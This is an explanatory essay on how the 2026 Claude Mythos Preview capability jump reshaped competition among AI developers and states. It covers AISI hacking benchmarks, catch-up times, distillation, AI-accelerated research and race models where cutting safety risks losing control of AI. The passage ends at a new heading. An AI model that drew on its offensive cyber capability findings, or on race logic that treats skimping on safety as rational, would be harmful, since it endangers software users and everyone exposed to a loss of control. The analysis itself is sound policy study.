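# How a jump in frontier AI capability changes competition between AI developers, governments and security services

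## What is a capability jump, and what are its equilibrium effects?

On 7 April 2026 the American AI developer Anthropic announced a general-purpose language model, Claude Mythos Preview, but declined to release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. A leak in March had already revealed the model's existence, and shares in seven security companies then fell by between 5% and 11%, according to Nolan's *Anthropic is giving companies … access to its unreleased Claude Mythos model* (2026).

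A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Frontier models improve constantly, and rivals, customers and governments already expect and plan for most of the improvement. A capability jump is an advance large and fast enough that others must change their plans before they can match it.

Identifying a jump requires a trend to compare it with. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) pooled about fifteen benchmarks and put Claude Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of trend at writing attack code, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, is more restrained and describes "a step up" in a field that was already advancing quickly.

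Whether seven months counts as a jump depends on the party. A rival developer weeks from finishing a comparable model has little to re-plan, while a legislature that needs several years to pass a law has a great deal. The important comparison is between the catch-up time (the time between one developer reaching a capability and a given rival matching it) and the time everyone else needs to respond.

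### Direct effects and equilibrium effects

The direct effect of a capability jump is what the new model can do that older ones could not, regardless of how anyone responds. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, for example, could find flaws in software and write working attacks on them with little human help. The equilibrium effect is the change that remains once every party has adjusted to the jump and to the others' adjustments. Rivals copy the model or speed up work on their own, governments restrict who may have it, and spies try to steal it. A state that fears falling behind permanently may consider attacking the data centres, or may prefer to bargain.

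A cheap way to copy a model is distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. The copyist needs a large supply of the stronger model's answers but no access to its internals, so a developer that keeps a model from the public also makes it harder to distil. Capability spreads further through open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and which cannot be withdrawn once published. Restricting access to a model limits the spread of its capability. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) records that firms in China and Russia, including Huawei and Kaspersky, could not obtain Mythos Preview at any point.

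The March fall in share prices was a first reaction rather than an equilibrium effect, since investors could reverse it the following week. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) describes a case in which the two differ. A laboratory finds evidence that its model is dangerous and must decide whether to publish. If it does, defenders who read the warning patch their systems. A rival also infers that the laboratory is probably ahead, because dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects. (OpenAI's chief executive called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos "fear-based marketing", which is roughly how a competitor would interpret such a warning.) The rival may then bring forward its next investment, even though it fully believes the warning and knows that haste has become riskier.

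Suppose a government pays laboratories to publish such warnings. This leads to more warnings and more patching. But the money also persuades laboratories with valuable leads to publish, so a warning becomes a better sign of progress, and the rival more often speeds up to catch up. That deters some of the leading laboratories from publishing after all. Over a wide range of cases in Ding's model, there end up being more warnings than before, and each is more likely to make the rival speed up, while the average progress of the laboratories that publish stays exactly the same. Someone who counted the warnings and checked their technical content would therefore miss the rival's acceleration.

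This is a model, and Ding concedes that whether the Mythos announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule cannot be determined from public records. There is better evidence that developers respond to such news. OpenAI has reported starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) expect software security to reach "a new equilibrium" in which defenders gain more from such models than attackers do. They say the transition may be tumultuous and give no date for its end.

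### The players and their aims

Developers want revenue, a leading position and some degree of safety, and a single decision can serve all three. Anthropic's restricted release gave defenders time. It also advertised the model and gave access to some of the world's largest technology companies, which would pay $25 per million input tokens (short chunks of text) and $125 per million output tokens once their free credits ran out. In the announcement, Anthropic also made the political argument that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead in AI technology". These benefits to Anthropic don't make its warning false, but they are a reason for readers to want someone else to test it.

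Competition can make developers rush, though it need not. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to release models too early, but also that firms may wait and let a rival discover the problems at its own expense. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which firms in a large enough market race towards human-level AI even when reaching it has negative expected value for them.

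Governments want security, economic growth and control over a technology that private companies mostly build. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that Mythos Preview proved AI models to be tools of national strategic consequence. It compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second World War. Amodei is not a neutral judge of AI's importance, but a government that even half believes the comparison will spend and restrict accordingly. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) predicts that some states will strive for "AI Sovereignty" as AI becomes more important to national security. Governments' aims also conflict. For example, testing every model before release gives a government more control but may slow the firms it relies on for growth.

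Security services want to collect other states' secrets, to be able to attack, and to defend their own state's systems, all without being detected. Much of this work depends on zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that the maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed. An agency that finds one can report it so that the maker fixes it for everybody, or keep it secret and use it to break in. A model that finds thousands of these flaws gives an agency more ways to break in, but a secret flaw is less useful when another service with a similar model may soon find it too. Anthropic discussed both the offensive and defensive capabilities of Mythos Preview with US officials from the start.

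### Two games with one number changed

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can show where these reactions might settle. In a simple example, two developers, A and B, each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, between racing (developing at full speed) and pacing (limiting capability growth to a rate that safety work can match). Each cell in the table lists A's payoff, then B's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

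| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

A player's best response is the choice with the highest payoff given what the other player does. If B paces, A gets 4 by pacing and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pacing and 2 by racing. Racing is A's best response either way, and B's too, because the table is symmetrical. So both race and get 2, although each would get 4 if both paced.

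That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. Mutual pacing is not one, because either developer could raise its payoff from 4 to 5 by racing instead. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines by the order of four payoffs. From highest to lowest, they are the temptation to exploit a cooperator (5 here), the reward for joint restraint (4), the punishment for joint defection (2) and the sucker's payoff for showing restraint alone (0). Trust does not help, because A would race even if it were certain that B would pace.

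The game changes if the temptation payoff falls from 5 to 3 for both players and the other payoffs stay the same. This could happen if racing alone turned out to carry a serious risk of losing control of the system, or if it invited sabotage. If B paces, A now does better to pace too (4 against 3), but if B races, A still does better to race (2 against 0). The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, one where both pace and one where both race, and both developers prefer the first. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

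Restraint can hold in the stag hunt because neither player gains by abandoning it first. Whether the players reach it depends on what each believes about the other. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B pacing. A's average payoff is then 4*p* from pacing and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from racing, so pacing is better only when *p* is above two-thirds. A developer that has no idea what its rival will do, and therefore sets *p* at one-half, will race.

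The threshold probability depends on the payoffs. If mutual racing becomes more dangerous and its payoff falls from 2 to 1, the threshold falls to one-half. Katzke and Futerman (2024) base their case for an international agreement on this property in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that the worse a race would be for both sides, the less certain each needs to be that the other is complying, so inspection can be "far from perfect". But an accident might also hurt the side that held back. If the payoff for pacing alone is −1 instead of 0 in the original stag hunt, the threshold rises to three-quarters.

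Restraint can be an equilibrium even in the prisoner's dilemma if the players meet repeatedly with no known last round, because each can punish a betrayal later. A capability jump may weaken that mechanism, since a developer or state that expects one lead to settle the whole contest has little reason to fear later punishment. Taking turns helps in the stag hunt, where the first player can pace and the second will see this and do the same, but it doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma played once. Even in the stag hunt, the second player must be able to see the first one's move, which is difficult when there is a long deployment lag (the time between a developer having a capability internally and others being able to observe or use it).

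Much of the dispute over whether restraint is possible is therefore about which numbers belong in the table. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race between states to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability at nearly every mental task, is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from the racers' own premise that such a system would overpower any military. If so, they argue, a state that builds one invites attack from a frightened rival and is itself in danger if it loses control of the system. Even if it keeps control, it risks its own democracy by giving a few people so much power. Their conclusion depends on governments seeing the dangers that way.

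*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lets that perception vary. Each of two states chooses to pause or to race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on expert surveys. When the states are nearly level and both fear catastrophe less than being beaten, racing is the only stable outcome. As their fear of catastrophe grows, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each state prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. If they fear catastrophe enough, both pause whatever the other does. When one state is far ahead, there is also a stable outcome in which the leader pauses, because it is confident of winning and afraid of an accident, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. A jump can therefore change the states' incentives to race or pause, as well as which state is ahead.

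Joint restraint is desirable only under some payoffs. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both cut corners earn 2 per round, while two careful players earn 1. Mutual care is better only if the maximum risk of disaster that a player can build up over the race exceeds about 13%. Someone who thinks the true risk is well below that sees no dilemma and will regard calls for pacing as calls to give up money.

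### Why most of the evidence concerns hacking

Most observed reactions to a jump come from cybersecurity, partly because Mythos Preview's most striking abilities were in that field. The model's hacking skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and Carlini and colleagues did not train it for hacking. Cybersecurity may therefore just be where a broader advance showed first.

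Cyber skill is also unusually easy to check. Standard tools can confirm that a program crashes in the way a model predicts. If the model finds a flaw that nobody knew about, it cannot have memorised that flaw from its training data. Few claims about an AI's strategic judgement or military value can be tested this way.

The evidence has gaps even within this field. The AI Security Institute tested the model on simulated networks with no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so the results show what it can do to weakly protected systems but not to well-protected ones. Reported software flaws rose steeply at organisations that used the model, but these organisations were also searching much harder, with up to $100 million in credits to spend. Epoch AI could not say how much of the rise came from the model rather than the spending. In April, outsiders could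 inspect very few of the flaws Anthropic had found, because more than 99% were still unpatched and publishing them would have been reckless.

The larger difficulty is applying these lessons outside software. In software, a head start helps because defenders can use the same model to find and fix a hole before attackers reach it, and the case for giving defenders early access depends on this. Amodei expects biological risks to follow soon and suspects that severe ones will be much harder to manage, because attackers have a strong advantage in biology. A few months' warning of a new pathogen helps much less than a few months' warning of a bug, and governments that watched the Mythos episode go fairly calmly could wrongly expect the same in biology.

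## How large are the jumps, and how long does a lead last?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has given successive frontier models the same hacking tests, so its results show how far Mythos Preview moved ahead and how soon others followed. One set has 95 "capture-the-flag" tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. In each task, the model must break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. The advanced tasks include reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), attacking encryption and unpacking disguised malware. Before April 2025, no model could complete a task at the highest level, "expert".

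AISI's other tests are cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to link many steps into one attack. In "The Last Ones", the model starts without a password and has to get through about 20 machines to reach a protected database. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. The table lists the results in the order AISI published them.

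| Model and date of report | Expert tasks | The Last Ones, full runs | Cooling Tower, full runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 73% | 3 of 10 | none |
| GPT-5.5, about three and a half weeks later | 71.4% (Mythos Preview now 68.6%) | 2 of 10 | none |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | – | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. Across its attempts it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. In the first tests, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both got stuck in Cooling Tower's ordinary computer network before reaching the industrial controls.

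AISI first reported that Mythos Preview scored 73% on the expert tasks, averaged over five runs with up to 50 million tokens each. A few weeks later, in a comparison with GPT-5.5, AISI gave Mythos Preview's score as 68.6%, 2.8 points below GPT-5.5's. New runs or a revised set of tasks could explain the drop. That 4.4-point change is larger than the gap between the two models, so Mythos Preview would lead if the first figure were used, though the gap is within the margin of error.

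Chance affects the range results even more. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% (a 95% confidence interval), so 3 against 2 is no evidence that either model is better. AISI's May report lists 3 full runs for GPT-5.5 instead of 2. Even the rise from 3 to 6 for the newer Mythos Preview could, on its own, be luck.

Epoch AI's index of pooled benchmarks also favours Mythos Preview over GPT-5.5. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners in April was seven months ahead of trend, while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a 90% interval of one to five. Epoch AI found that some of the early comparisons that seemed to show a tie had used a much weaker version of Mythos Preview. Several of the tests were also too easy for both models to show a gap.

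### A jump or a steeper trend?

AISI also expresses hacking ability as a time horizon, the length of the tasks a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, which means growing by a factor of 2.8 a year. In February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or a factor of 5.9 a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

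AISI cannot tell whether these two models are an isolated break or the start of a faster trend, largely because its tasks have become too easy. Only six would take a human eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, even though AISI deliberately keeps the limit low, at 2.5 million tokens. A test that a model never fails can show only the minimum level of its ability. The evidence for the earlier trend is stronger. Leaving out any single model moves the estimated doubling time of 4.7 months only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and results from METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks.

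Some of the surprise in April therefore depended on which forecast people were using. The jump looked much larger to a planner who still relied on the eight-month figure than to one who knew AISI's February estimate, which was internal at the time.

Progress on general measures of AI ability also began to speed up before Mythos Preview. Epoch AI compared four such measures from 2023 onward and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The best explanation was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models brought a one-off rise in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models, so the same invention can produce both a jump and a steeper trend.

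The size of the Mythos jump also depends on the skill. Epoch AI finds a clear advance in writing attacks on known flaws, but is much less sure about an advance in finding flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited piece of software, had already run several AI scanners over it. Mythos Preview found one more flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered the model as good as elite security researchers. The two verdicts are compatible, because even a strong model will find few new flaws in code that other strong tools have just searched.

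Combined revenue is another check on whether AI as a whole has sped up, but it can mislead. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. But OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so growth in the total speeds up as Anthropic's share of it rises. Trend lines for frontier models can mislead in the same way, because they follow whichever developer is ahead. The line can steepen when a faster-improving company takes the lead, even if no company has accelerated.

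### How long do rivals take to catch up?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it expected another company to take six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking skills, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Judging by AISI's first tests, OpenAI did so in less than a month. On Epoch AI's index, however, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about four months of ordinary progress behind the version of Mythos that Anthropic's partners had. A fair estimate of Anthropic's lead over its nearest American rival is therefore between a few weeks and four months.

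OpenAI cannot have built GPT-5.5 in the weeks after the announcement, so it must have been close to finishing the model already. The short catch-up time mostly shows that the two companies were working in parallel. A rival in that position can catch up without learning anything from the leader, so secrecy would have done little to slow OpenAI.

Estimates of how far Chinese developers trail American ones vary with the measure used. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* gives an average lag of about seven months behind American frontier models since 2023. Figures from Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, suggest that the gap in performance has shrunk. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that the firm's measure of this gap averaged 10% to 15% over the preceding year, then fell to 9% in May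 2026 and 6% in June. By October the gap was around 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper.

A gap in test scores is hard to convert into months, because the gap shrinks as models approach the highest possible score, even if the follower is as many months behind as before. Harder tests showed a much wider gap that same summer. On 23 July the American standards agency NIST published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

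Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did far better. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported similar results for the two models on three new ranges. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, so Moonshot took about four months to catch up. Epoch AI judged Mythos 5 only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, so one could also count from Preview's release in April, which gives about six months.

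The new ranges have antivirus software, signed network traffic and patched machines, so they are somewhat closer to a real company's network than The Last Ones. On one of them, "Doing Life", Kimi K3.1 Pro finished 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 finished 2, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). These numbers are too small to rank the two models. Neither finished the hardest range. Mythos 5 was no longer Anthropic's best model by then, so Moonshot had caught up with where Anthropic was in June.

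Open-weight models need a separate estimate because nobody can recall them once they are released. AISI estimated that they trailed the best closed models at hacking by six to ten months through most of 2025 and by four to seven months in July 2026, and in December it found the gap broadly unchanged. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models about four months behind the American frontier, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, a month after releasing the model. A government would measure the lead up to November if it was worried about criminals, but up to October or earlier if it was worried about the Chinese state.

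Open models become more dangerous even if their gap to the frontier stays the same, because their capabilities rise as the frontier advances. If the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a model 4.7 months behind the leader can manage tasks half as long. As the leader's time horizon grows from 20 minutes to 20 hours, the trailing model's grows from 10 minutes to 10 hours, which is a much more serious capability.

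### What shortens a lead?

American companies and officials attribute much of China's speed to distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax ran the largest campaign, with over 13 million exchanges. According to Just Security, which argues for sanctions, MiniMax wanted to improve its models' coding and use of software tools, Moonshot also collected examples of tool use, and DeepSeek used Claude partly as a grader, whose scores can guide another model's training. When Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours.

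Governments took up the dispute during the year. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to a November Reuters report, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington regards distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

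The number of exchanges reflects the companies' effort but doesn't measure how much they gained. Just Security concedes that outsiders can hardly measure the benefit, which depends on the skill copied and on how the company uses the data. American developers also have reason to overstate the benefit because they want protection from cheap competitors, while Chinese developers have reason to understate it because they want credit for their engineering.

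Chinese firms could not obtain Mythos Preview, so ordinary distillation of it can hardly explain how Moonshot matched that model's successor by October. But Moonshot could have learned from other American models, such as GPT-5.5, which OpenAI sold to the public with safeguards meant to block malicious hacking requests. Distillation probably helps most with general coding and reasoning, and these models' hacking skill came largely from those abilities.

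A shortage of computing power makes it harder for followers to catch up. According to an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security, the United States has about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China has 14%. Chinese developers have worked around the shortage by renting chips abroad and moving training data to computing centres in Southeast Asia. A senior American official said in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia chips.

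Theft of a model's parameters would shorten a lead much more than distillation does, because a thief with enough chips could run the stolen model almost at once without training a copy. Ideas spread more easily than parameters, since a researcher can take a method to a new employer or read it in a published paper. Even just knowing that a method works helps a rival, which can then stop spending money on the alternatives. Developers consider such hints valuable. Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) because it "could accelerate other AI developers".

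Falling costs help followers because a somewhat weaker model that costs a tenth as much can make up part of the difference by working longer or trying more often. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on its ranges. The models got further the more tokens they used, and AISI expects improvement beyond that limit. At Mythos Preview's list prices, 100 million tokens would cost $2,500 if all were input and $12,500 if all were output.

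### What could lengthen a lead?

AI that speeds up AI research could reverse this pattern if the leader benefits more than its rivals. Suppose a leader is six months ahead and doubles its speed, while the follower continues as before. After a year, the leader has made 24 months' worth of ordinary progress and the follower 12, so the lead has grown from six months' worth to 18. If both double their speed, the lead shrinks in calendar time from six months to three, because the follower covers the same six months' worth of ordinary progress twice as fast.

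The best evidence on the leader's speed is METR's study of Anthropic. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores (including those of unreleased models), computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

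The part of the calculation that METR could publish uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's general capability index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the change. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

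Doubling overall progress would require a much larger increase in what researchers get done, because capability grows through training compute as well as better methods (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. If compute and methods each contributed half of the old progress, and compute keeps growing at the same rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. If methods contributed two-thirds, they must improve two and a half times as fast.

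Methods in turn depend on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Making two to three times as many improvements then takes four to nine times the labour. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra roughly estimates that ten times the labour is needed. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. The similarity of the two figures gives the estimate some support, but it depends heavily on the square-root assumption, and people are poor judges of their own productivity.

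Such progress could compound if better models speed up the research that produces the next ones. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, though researchers described "signs of life" there.

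The doubling is uncertain. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR says the lower figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that other developers tune their models more closely to the tests. The tests also have clear right answers, and models are nearing the maximum scores, so success on them may not carry over to messier work. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capability and safety work, and readers cannot examine the evidence that METR considered most important.

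Some facts also count in METR's favour. It took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the models, and its team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated R&D. Cotra reports that Anthropic wrote in early November, in a filing for a sale of shares, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, on the basis of models it expected to build. Predicting rapid progress in such a filing warns regulators and also attracts investors.

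Unreleased models make a lead harder to measure even if nobody accelerates. Mowshowitz observes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with an otherwise unchanged pace, but that Anthropic's internal models do not fit that pattern. The catch-up times above compare only models that outsiders could test. The real lead is the visible gap plus the leader's deployment lag, minus the follower's. If a rival releases a matching model five months after the leader's release, but the leader had held its model back for four months and the rival for one, the real lead was eight months.

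The American companies' internal lead could therefore be growing even though AISI found that open-weight models remain four to seven months behind. AISI's comparison does show that, by December 2026, no such growth had yet reached the models it covered.

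## What do formal models predict when one side pulls ahead?

Economists studied leads long before AI, in models of patent races, where several firms pay for research and only the first to finish gets the patent. Suppose the patent is worth 10 and each research step costs 1. The leader needs three more steps and the follower needs four. If both take one step per period and can see each other's progress, the follower will spend its money and lose, so it does better to quit at once. With no rival left, the leader can then slow down. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg et al., 1983) showed that even a tiny head start can drive a rival out in this way.

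The follower keeps racing if it can leapfrog, which means overtaking the leader before the leader can respond. This can happen when research depends on luck, or when the leader learns of the follower's progress only after a delay. In the example, the follower's remaining steps cost 4, so continuing is worthwhile only if its chance of winning is above 40%. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Harris and Vickers found that when luck matters, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work hardest when they are nearly level. A jump that opens a wide gap should therefore reduce effort in a patent race, and effort should rise again if the follower closes the gap.

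AI developers have weaker reasons to give up than these firms, because no patent keeps the runner-up out of the market. OpenAI came close to matching Mythos Preview within months and sold its model to the public. A developer in that position can earn back its investment without overtaking the leader.

A jump can also destroy part of the leader's existing advantage. In December 1906 the Royal Navy commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a battleship with ten 12-inch guns instead of the usual four, and steam turbines that made it faster than earlier battleships. It outclassed every older battleship, and Britain had more of those than any other country. Germany had little hope of matching the old British fleet, but now it mainly had to match the new ships, and it began building its own in 1907.

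Britain had a reasonable case for building HMS Dreadnought, even though it made its own older battleships obsolete. American and Japanese designers were already working on similar ships, so the old fleet would soon have lost its value anyway. Britain also had more shipbuilding capacity than Germany, and could use it to build the new design. When war came in 1914, after an expensive race, Britain still had more dreadnoughts. Computing power is similar to shipbuilding capacity, because developers can use it to build each new generation of AI models. A new model makes the leader's older ones obsolete, but the American share of the world's high-end computing capacity remains as useful as before.

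### When caution costs speed

Patent-race models leave out the danger of the technology itself. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, added it in a model that most later work builds on or argues with. Their model has four steps:

1. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
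3. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
4. The AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* measures enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

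The risk depends on what the teams know when they choose. The table gives the results of the model's formulas for two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 2.

| What each team knows | Safety level in equilibrium | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 1 | 0% |
| Only its own capability | Half its own capability | 33% |
| Both capabilities | The leader's equals the size of its lead, up to 1 | 42% |

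Two teams that know nothing each expect to win half the time. If one of them cuts its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.005, but it adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. These effects cancel out, so the team gains nothing by reducing safety.

In a model where two teams each know only their own capability, a team takes risks when it is weak. The stronger team still wins, so the risk of disaster is serious only when both teams are weak.

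If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. If the leader is 0.3 ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.3, the follower can match its score only by cutting its own safety to zero. An AI with no safety always causes a disaster, and at full enmity a disaster is no better for the follower than losing, so it has no reason to compete. If the leader chose any more safety, the follower could win while keeping some safety of its own, so it would compete. A lead of 1 or more therefore allows complete safety, and the level falls towards zero as the lead shrinks.

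In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race becomes safer when one side visibly jumps ahead and more dangerous when the other quickly catches up. The AI Security Institute's first comparison of GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview found the two within the margin of error. The model predicts the least caution in a public near-tie like this.

"Racing to the Precipice" warns that an AI race can become more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities, but this warning is weaker when the teams are less hostile. In a two-team race where capability and skimping on safety matter equally (μ = 1), the risk of disaster at full enmity is 67% whether capabilities are private or public. If enmity falls to 0.5, the risk is 56% when capabilities are private and 42% when they are public. Adding more teams always raises the risk when capabilities are public. When they are private and capability matters much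 more than skimping on safety, adding teams can lower the risk because a weak team is less likely to win.

### When luck matters

In that model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets the weaker side win by luck. If one state's performance (capability minus safety) exceeds the other's by *d*, its probability of winning is 1/(1 + e<sup>−*md*</sup>), where *m* is a parameter called decisiveness and e is about 2.718. With a performance lead of 0.1, the leading state has a 52% chance of winning when *m* = 1 and a 65% chance when *m* = 6, and is nearly certain to win when *m* = 60.

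Whether it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities depends on how much luck affects the outcome. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut corners on safety. But cutting corners gains them little when luck decides most of the outcome. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with high enmity, public information is safer than private information when *m*, which is higher when luck matters less, is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. Armstrong and colleagues got their result by assuming the extreme case, in which *m* is infinite.

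Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to catch up, and by the time it discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. With the satellite Sputnik, by contrast, the Soviet Union publicly demonstrated a lead that was only slight. The United States gave its own delayed programme priority and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race.

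Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it. The missile case fits poorly, because the two sides were mostly building more of a weapon they already had, and the Americans were misinformed as well as uncertain. It does show that a false belief about a lead can cause as much racing as a real lead.

A follower's hostility also affects whether a wide gap is safe. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that a weak or only moderately hostile follower does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. By Emery-Xu and colleagues' account, a wider gap lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high. A government has more reason to use a risky technology if it expects a bitter enemy to gain power over it.

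### Racing and pacing over time

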